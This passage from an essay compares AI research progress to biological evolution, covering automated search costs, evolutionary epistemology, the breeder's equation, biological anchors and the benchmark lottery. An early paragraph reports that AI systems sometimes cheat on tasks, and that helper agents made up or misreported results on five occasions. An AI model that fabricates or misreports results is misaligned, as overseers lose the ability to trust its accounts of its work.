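| FunSearch | up to 20 minutes on one processor | millions |
| AlphaEvolve | up to about 100 compute-hours | thousands |
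| Autoresearch | 5 minutes on one chip | about 100 a night |
| Scaffolds for mathematics questions | $1 to $10 | 50 to 90 |
| Papers on open questions (Kirgis and colleagues) | days of an expert's time | 2 |

The cost of scoring doesn't alone decide whether a search succeeds. Scaffolds were fairly cheap to score, but the score was so noisy that the search picked poor ones. AlphaEvolve's scorer for matrix multiplication avoids this noise by rounding every number to an integer or a half-integer and checking that the method is exact. When a score falls between these extremes, designers protect it by holding some tests back. AIDE², an automated loop that improves the tools and instructions of another such loop, checks its changes on separate benchmarks before it keeps them. This protection matters more as agents improve. Chan and colleagues note that current AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks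 and misrepresent their work. Kirgis and colleagues looked for such cheating in their own logs and found no significant cases, but they did find five occasions when helper agents had made up or misreported results. The main agent, which had been told to check the helpers' work, corrected all five.

Testing candidate ideas for frontier models is expensive. Under the lowest of Epoch AI's assumptions, training GPT-4.5 took about 86 million chip-hours and cost $130 million. Novikov and colleagues describe tests of up to 100 chip-hours per candidate as feasible, but 100 chip-hours is only about a millionth of the compute used to train GPT-4.5. A trial at 1% of the full run would cost $1.3 million, so testing 3,000 candidates that way would cost $3.9 billion, nearly four-fifths of OpenAI's estimated budget for research and development compute in 2024.

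An automated search for better training methods at the frontier would therefore have to rely on small runs, far fewer candidates, or both. The estimates of σ differ on whether small runs are good enough, and these searches don't resolve the question. Chan and colleagues call it unclear, though they think researchers might find better ways to extrapolate. Searches that speed up a kernel avoid the problem, because a faster kernel saves the same share of its running time in a small model as in a large one, provided the matrices have similar shapes. A change to the optimizer or the data is not guaranteed to help a large model as much as a small one.

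These experiments also don't show how much of frontier research consists of problems with a ready-made score. Kirgis and colleagues don't know, and they point out that progress might not depend on open-ended research. Cunningham and colleagues build the same uncertainty into their model, in which AI systems can become much better at specific optimization tasks without getting better at every kind of algorithmic improvement, and the kinds that lag hold back the others. Laboratories spend a good deal of effort on kernels, training speed and settings that a computer can score. They also have to decide which of those scores will still be meaningful for a model 100 times larger, and so far the people who write the scoring programs have decided this.

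## Where the comparison with evolution breaks down

In an automated search, a language model proposes changes that seem likely to work, and a person decides what counts as an improvement. Natural selection has neither. Philosophers argued over such differences long before the comparison was applied to AI research. Thagard (1980), in *Against Evolutionary Epistemology*, called the similarities between the development of species and of scientific theories superficial. In *Philosophy of Science and the Theory of Natural Selection*, Losee points out that the comparison's value depends on how much weight one gives the differences. For AI research, a difference matters if it changes how fast the search goes or which methods it finds.

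### Researchers aim their variants

The oldest objection is the one that Hull's critics raised, that scientists aim at solving problems while mutations have no aim. Kronfeldner (2010), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, traces much of the dispute to three meanings of "blind":

- Random: every variant is equally likely to appear.
- Undirected: a variant's usefulness has no influence on its chance of appearing.
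- Unjustified: nobody knows in advance whether the variant will work.

Mutations are undirected but not random, since some parts of the genome mutate more often than others. New hypotheses are unjustified, but Kronfeldner argues that they are directed. The chemist August Kekulé, for example, used his knowledge of benzene both to guess that its molecule forms a ring and to judge the guess. Kronfeldner calls this "coupling", because the same knowledge helps to produce an idea and to select it. Moonshot's choice of weight decay, a known remedy, for Muon's growing weights is another example. The researchers still had to run the test, but their knowledge made them more likely to test a useful variant.

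In principle, someone could measure coupling by comparing how often researchers' changes help with how often random changes would. If one in 100 possible changes to a training recipe would help, and one in ten of the changes that researchers try does, then researchers find as many improvements as a random search would with ten times as many trials.

Kaznatcheev and Kording agree that new ideas in deep learning don't look random, but argue that the effects of biological variation aren't uniformly random either, because development adjusts the rest of the body to a mutation. So a theory that equates random genetic change with random change in the body fails for biology too.

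Stein and Lipton (1989) had already made a similar reply in *Where Guesses Come From*. They compare heuristics, the rules that limit which guesses scientists consider, to a half-formed wing. Such a wing is no use for flying, but it may have helped an animal trap insects, and it made a full wing much more likely to evolve. Like Campbell, they argue that many heuristics came from earlier blind trial and error.

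Kronfeldner rejects this reply. A half-wing makes some variants more likely because of what selection favoured in the past, not because the animal needs them now, whereas researchers respond to the problem they are working on. Her objection also applies to Kaznatcheev and Kording, who explain why so many changes to a neural network still give a working model, but not why researchers choose the changes they do. The critics seem to be right on this point. But Kronfeldner adds that both sides accept the same facts about how scientists think and disagree mostly about whether to call the process Darwinian.

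Stein and Lipton borrow a story from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to make a point that matters more for the pace of research. A con man writes to a list of gamblers, telling half of them that a team will win and the other half that it will lose. He then repeats the trick with only those who got the correct prediction. If he starts with 1,024 names, after ten rounds one gambler has received ten correct predictions in a row and thinks the con man can see the future.

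Published AI research can mislead readers in the same way. Laboratories publish the changes that worked and seldom the ones that failed, which makes researchers look better at choosing what to try than they are. Kronfeldner finds no clear evidence that a scientist's mind runs hidden trials of this kind. In experiments she cites, a longer break from a problem didn't make a sudden insight more likely, but getting stuck and then coming across a useful clue did. A laboratory's hidden trials are easier to find because computers log them. In Karpathy's smaller run, a language model proposed all 83 changes, yet the agent discarded 68 of them.

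### Inheritance between laboratories

Animals inherit genes from their parents, but AI methods also spread between unrelated fields. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh et al., 2026) gives several examples. The mathematics behind backpropagation first appeared in a 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors, which did not mention neural networks. Attention, the central operation of the transformer, came from research on machine translation, and AlphaFold2 later adapted it to predict the shapes of proteins. The U-Net, a network for outlining structures in medical images, became the core of many image generators.

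AI models also inherit what earlier models learned. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) note in *The Benchmark Lottery* that most papers building on the Vision Transformer, an image classifier, start from its published weights instead of training from scratch. Kaznatcheev and Kording treat training as part of a model's development, so starting from trained weights is like a child being born with its mother's education. The biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed that animals inherit some of what their parents acquire in life, but biologists now reject this for genetic inheritance.

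The best reply is that these differences make research an unusual kind of evolution but leave room for selection. Bacteria also pass genes to bacteria that are not their offspring. Kronfeldner accepts that even directed variation is compatible with Darwinism in a wide sense, which requires only that selection still plays a part. Researchers who copy a method still have to test whether it works in their own model, as Moonshot did with Muon.

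Laboratories can copy one another's ideas, whereas separate species mostly inherit only from their own ancestors, and this can change the pace of progress a great deal. Suppose ten laboratories each find a different 10% efficiency gain in a year. If each used only its own work, each would end the year 10% ahead. If they all copied one another and the gains multiplied, each would be about 2.6 times as efficient ($1.1^{10}$). The real benefit would be smaller because gains often overlap. Copying can also make a field settle on an answer too early. Lotfi and colleagues cite models of scientific communities in which well-connected groups agree sooner, but less connected groups are more likely to reach the right answer.

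### A few large bets

Natural selection works on large populations, whereas a laboratory trains few models at full size. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the cost of GPT-4.5 is $130 million, so OpenAI could not have trained a hundred versions and kept the best. Kronfeldner makes the related point that individual scientists usually try one idea after another instead of letting many copies of competing ideas multiply.

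Defenders of the comparison can answer that the population consists of small trials and research groups. OpenAI alone ranks about 300 projects, and thousands of groups outside it test variants of one another's methods. If so, selection works well on changes that researchers can test in small trials and poorly on choices they make once per model, such as its size.

In population genetics, as a rule of thumb, chance outweighs selection when a variant's advantage per generation is smaller than about one divided by the population size. If ideas spread the same way, chance would dominate for advantages below about 10% among ten leading laboratories, and below about 0.05% among 2,000 research groups. Laboratories can partly escape this rule because they can measure a 2% gain and deliberately adopt the change that produced it. They can't do this when two companies' models differ in design, data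 and size all at once, and they may then copy a design that contributed nothing to the better model's success.

### Could the comparison predict the pace?

Animal breeders can predict how fast selection will improve a herd. They use the breeder's equation:

$$R = h^2 S$$

Here S is how far the selected parents exceed the herd's average, $h^2$ is the heritability (the share of that advantage their offspring inherit), and R is the gain per generation.

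To apply the equation to AI, suppose that researchers choose to build on methods that are 40% more efficient than the average method. The table shows the yearly gain in software efficiency for several heritabilities and generation times, with S and R measured in logarithms.

| Heritability | One generation a year | Four a year | Twelve a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.07 times | 1.3 times | 2.2 times |
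| 0.5 | 1.2 times | 2.0 times | 7.5 times |
| 0.8 | 1.3 times | 2.9 times | 25 times |

These figures range from almost no progress to faster progress than most published estimates. Without measurements of heritability or generation time, the evolutionary view therefore cannot be used to predict pace. Kaznatcheev and Kording compare themselves to early naturalists, who described heredity without knowing about DNA.

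To make a prediction, researchers would first have to decide whether traits are inherited by papers or by scientists. If scientists inherit them, a generation might last a decade, and none of the columns in the table would apply. If papers do, researchers could estimate the length of a generation from the typical delay between a method's publication and the first work that builds on it. To estimate heritability, they would have to compare papers with the ones they built on. If papers were no more similar in efficiency to their sources than to other papers from the same year, the heritability of efficiency would be close to zero.

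Selection is easier to measure. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* gives the standard equation:

$$p' = p \times \frac{w}{\bar w}$$

Here p is a method's share of the population, p′ is its share one generation later, w is its fitness, or growth rate, and $\bar w$ is the average fitness. Suppose 10% of this year's papers use the ReLU activation function and are twice as fit as the rest. ReLU's share will then rise to 18% after one year, 31% after two and 47% after three.

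Fitting this equation to the NeurIPS archive could easily give a circular result. If researchers calculate ReLU's fitness from how fast it spread, they can't use that fitness to explain why it spread. They would need a measure of fitness that was available beforehand, such as the reduction in loss that the first papers reported, and would have to check whether it predicted which methods spread.

The strongest quantitative result in this area is McNerney and colleagues' finding that progress slows when many parts depend on one another. It requires none of these quantities and applies to any search that keeps only improvements.

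### How much computing did evolution do?

Forecasters have also used biological evolution to estimate how much compute the search for general intelligence might take. They argue that natural selection produced human brains very inefficiently, so engineers who simulated the whole process would need at most as much compute as evolution used. This argument doesn't require AI research to work like evolution.

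Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The calculation multiplies three numbers. Animals with neurons have existed for somewhat less than a billion years, or about $10^{16}$ seconds to the nearest power of ten. Perhaps $10^{21}$ of them were alive at a typical moment, most of them as small as worms, and each brain did the equivalent of about $10^4$ operations a second:

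$$10^{16} \times 10^{21} \times 10^{4} = 10^{41} \text{ operations}$$

Training GPT-4.5 took about 86 million chip-hours under Epoch AI's lowest assumptions. At $10^{15}$ operations a second, that is about $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. The estimate for evolution, $10^{41}$ operations, is roughly 300 trillion times as much. If the largest training runs kept growing 4.2-fold a year, they would reach that total after about 23 years. The evolution estimate was one of Cotra's six reference points, and she gave it a weight of 10%.

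The estimate may be too low even as an upper bound. It counts the compute needed to simulate brains but not their environment, which could take far more. Evolution on Earth may also have been very lucky, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence evolved, so they will always find that it evolved on their own planet, even if it failed to evolve on almost every similar one. If it evolved on one such planet in a million, repeating evolution until it worked would take about a million attempts, or $10^{47}$ operations. Human existence alone doesn't show whether intelligence was a one-in-a-million outcome or close to certain.

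Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that this selection effect doesn't distort. Octopuses and crows evolved considerable intelligence separately from humans, which suggests the later steps were not extremely unlikely. But the ancestors they share with us already had nerve cells, whose evolution could have been the unlikely step. The conclusion also depends on a disputed question in probability. Some philosophers think our existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist, which would favour the view that intelligence evolves easily, but others reject that rule.

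Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, objected to the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), arguing that natural selection and AI developers use computation in such different ways that the amount one needs is very weak evidence of the amount the other needs. This is a strong objection to treating $10^{41}$ as a forecast and a weaker one to treating it as a ceiling. In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had come to expect AI systems to speed up AI research, and not because of anything she had learned about evolution.

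### Which methods suit the available chips

Evolution has no target, and on most accounts it produces variety instead of steady progress. But AI research has become much more uniform since 2012, as neural networks, and later transformers, replaced many competing methods. The evolutionary view can explain this only through the environment that selects among methods, and the available hardware is a large part of that environment.

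In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Graphics processors (GPUs) are the standard example. Engineers designed them to draw images for video games, which requires many simple calculations at once, and neural networks happen to need the same kind of calculation. Backpropagation had existed for decades before GPUs made it practical to train large networks. Hooker's examples of ideas that lost out include capsule networks, an alternative image-recognition design whose operations run poorly on GPUs.

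Poor hardware support slows the search for better versions of a design. Suppose two designs have equal potential but one runs at a tenth of the speed on existing chips. A laboratory that gives each the same number of chip-hours can run 1,000 trials of the fast design and 100 of the slow one. If the quality of variants follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the best variant of the fast design will have an expected quality of 7.5, compared with 5.2 for the slow one. After a few years the fast design will look better, and companies will build chips that suit it even more closely.

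The hardware lottery also complicates Sutton's argument that methods which use more computation win in the end, because which methods win depends on the chips that exist. The LSTM makes poor use of a GPU because it has to read a text in order. This can't fully explain the transformer's success, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer also needed far fewer operations. But hardware is probably part of the reason researchers have hardly tuned LSTMs at scale.

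### The benchmark lottery

Benchmarks are the other large part of the environment, because most AI papers have to show a better score than earlier work. Dehghani and colleagues tested how much the winner depends on the benchmark's choice of tasks.

Researchers took the scores of more than 55 leading models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, and ranked the models by average score on each of the 70 possible selections of four tasks. Six different models came first on at least one selection, and nearly 60 of the selections gave a different order for the top three.

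They found similar disagreement in other areas. VTAB tests how well image models adapt to 19 new tasks in three groups: ordinary photographs, specialised images such as medical scans, and questions about the structure of a scene. Of the 32 models, a different one ranked first in each group. On average, the ranking on a single task had a correlation of about 0.6 with the ranking on the whole benchmark, so the two rankings agreed on about 80% of pairs of models. On a few tasks the correlation was negative. For seven methods of learning to play 46 Atari games, the average correlation was 0.49, or agreement on about 75% of pairs.

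Long Range Arena compares efficient versions of the transformer on long inputs. The model that ranked first overall did so by doing fairly well on every task, without coming first on any of the five for which Dehghani and colleagues list separate rankings. When they recalculated the ranking on four tasks at a time, a different model came first in two of the four cases they list. A researcher who needed a model for only one kind of input would have done better to choose a different one from the overall winner.

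The problem may be smaller for large improvements than these experiments suggest. The 55 language models were all among the best of their time, and small changes easily reorder models that perform similarly. A method that halves the compute needed for training would probably come out ahead on most selections of tasks. The choice of benchmark matters most for improvements of a few percent and for methods with unusual strengths.

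Dehghani and colleagues also describe how a benchmark becomes compulsory. GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, is meant to measure general understanding of language, but seven of its eight tasks involve comparing two pieces of text. Transformers have an advantage on such tasks because they can let the words of one text attend directly to the words of the other. Dehghani and colleagues checked the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and all of them used GLUE. A researcher with a very different design therefore had to compete on tasks that suited the transformer, against models that others had already tuned on them.

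### The dispute over benchmarks in 2026

Lotfi and colleagues argue that selection by benchmarks does unseen harm by removing ideas before anyone finds new uses for them. They compare these later uses to exaptation in biology, where a trait that evolved for one purpose comes to serve another. The small bones of the mammalian middle ear, for example, were once part of the jaw. Their example from AI is the LSTM, published in 1997, which attracted little attention for years while the field preferred support vector machines, which scored better at the time. LSTMs were later used in voice assistants with millions of users.

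Established methods are also hard to replace. Neural approaches to machine translation existed by 1997, but statistical methods dominated until the 2010s, partly because they had accumulated years of tuning and software. A new approach has to reproduce much of that work before its scores are competitive.

Some writers borrow machine learning researcher Benjamin Recht's description of the field as a "massively parallel genetic algorithm", in which researchers pursue goals they can approach in small, measurable steps and ignore the rest. These writers worry most about AI safety research, where people don't agree on what success would mean and no one has shown that higher scores bring them closer to it.

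The main difficulty with Lotfi and colleagues' argument is that all their examples are ideas that eventually succeeded. Ideas that researchers abandoned for good because of benchmarks have left little trace, so their number is unknown. Shulman and Bostrom identified the same kind of selection effect in the history of intelligence. Lotfi and colleagues accept that they can't identify what the field has lost. They reply that people protect endangered species without knowing which ones will turn out to be useful, and they cite evidence that the range of topics in AI research has stopped growing. But it could also have stopped growing because researchers correctly abandoned what doesn't work, and Lotfi and colleagues accept that there are possible causes other than benchmarks.

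Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, is more concerned with who can take part. When reviewers expect large models and long tables of results, a good idea from a small laboratory may never be seriously considered. He proposes that researchers state what pattern an idea predicts and then design the smallest experiment that could reveal it. For example, mixup is a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels. If it works as its inventors thought, a model's output should change almost in a straight line as one image blends into another, which a researcher can check on a modest budget. The proposal would make trials cheaper and more informative, but it wouldn't show whether a change still helps at a much larger scale.

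In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems argues that reusing benchmarks has done much less damage than theory allows. In theory, a test loses its value once researchers have used it to guide far more models than it has questions, because their choices gradually adapt to that particular test. Hardt's explanation is that the useful product of a benchmark is the ranking of models, and rankings are robust. The best evidence comes from a 2019 study by Recht and colleagues, who rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, by repeating the original procedure. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that did better on the old test still did better on the new one.

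Hardt and the critics are mostly answering different questions. Recht and colleagues collected new photographs for the same task and found that the ranking of methods held. When Dehghani and colleagues changed the tasks, the ranking often changed too. Benchmarks are fairly reliable for identifying the best method for a given task, but they can't be used to tell whether the field chose the right task. That choice determines which kinds of variant researchers build next.

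### Mechanism and description

Some parts of the evolutionary view are causes that a researcher could change to see the effect. Selection by the environment is the best supported, because Dehghani and colleagues changed the tasks and got different winners. The dependence between parts is another. A laboratory could check its logs to see whether trials succeed more often when fewer settings in a training recipe affect one another.

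Other parts of the comparison only redescribe what happened. *Updating Evolutionary Epistemology* accepts blind variation and selective retention as an abstract description of any evolving process, but objects to using it to explain in detail how culture changes. Calling each year's conference papers a generation, or a popular method fit, is also only a description as long as nobody has measured the heritability of methods or predicted their fitness in advance. The comparison helps explain why research favoured transformers and GPUs, and why some improvements came in bursts, but it gives no independent estimate of how much faster the search would go with ten times the researchers or ten times the chips.
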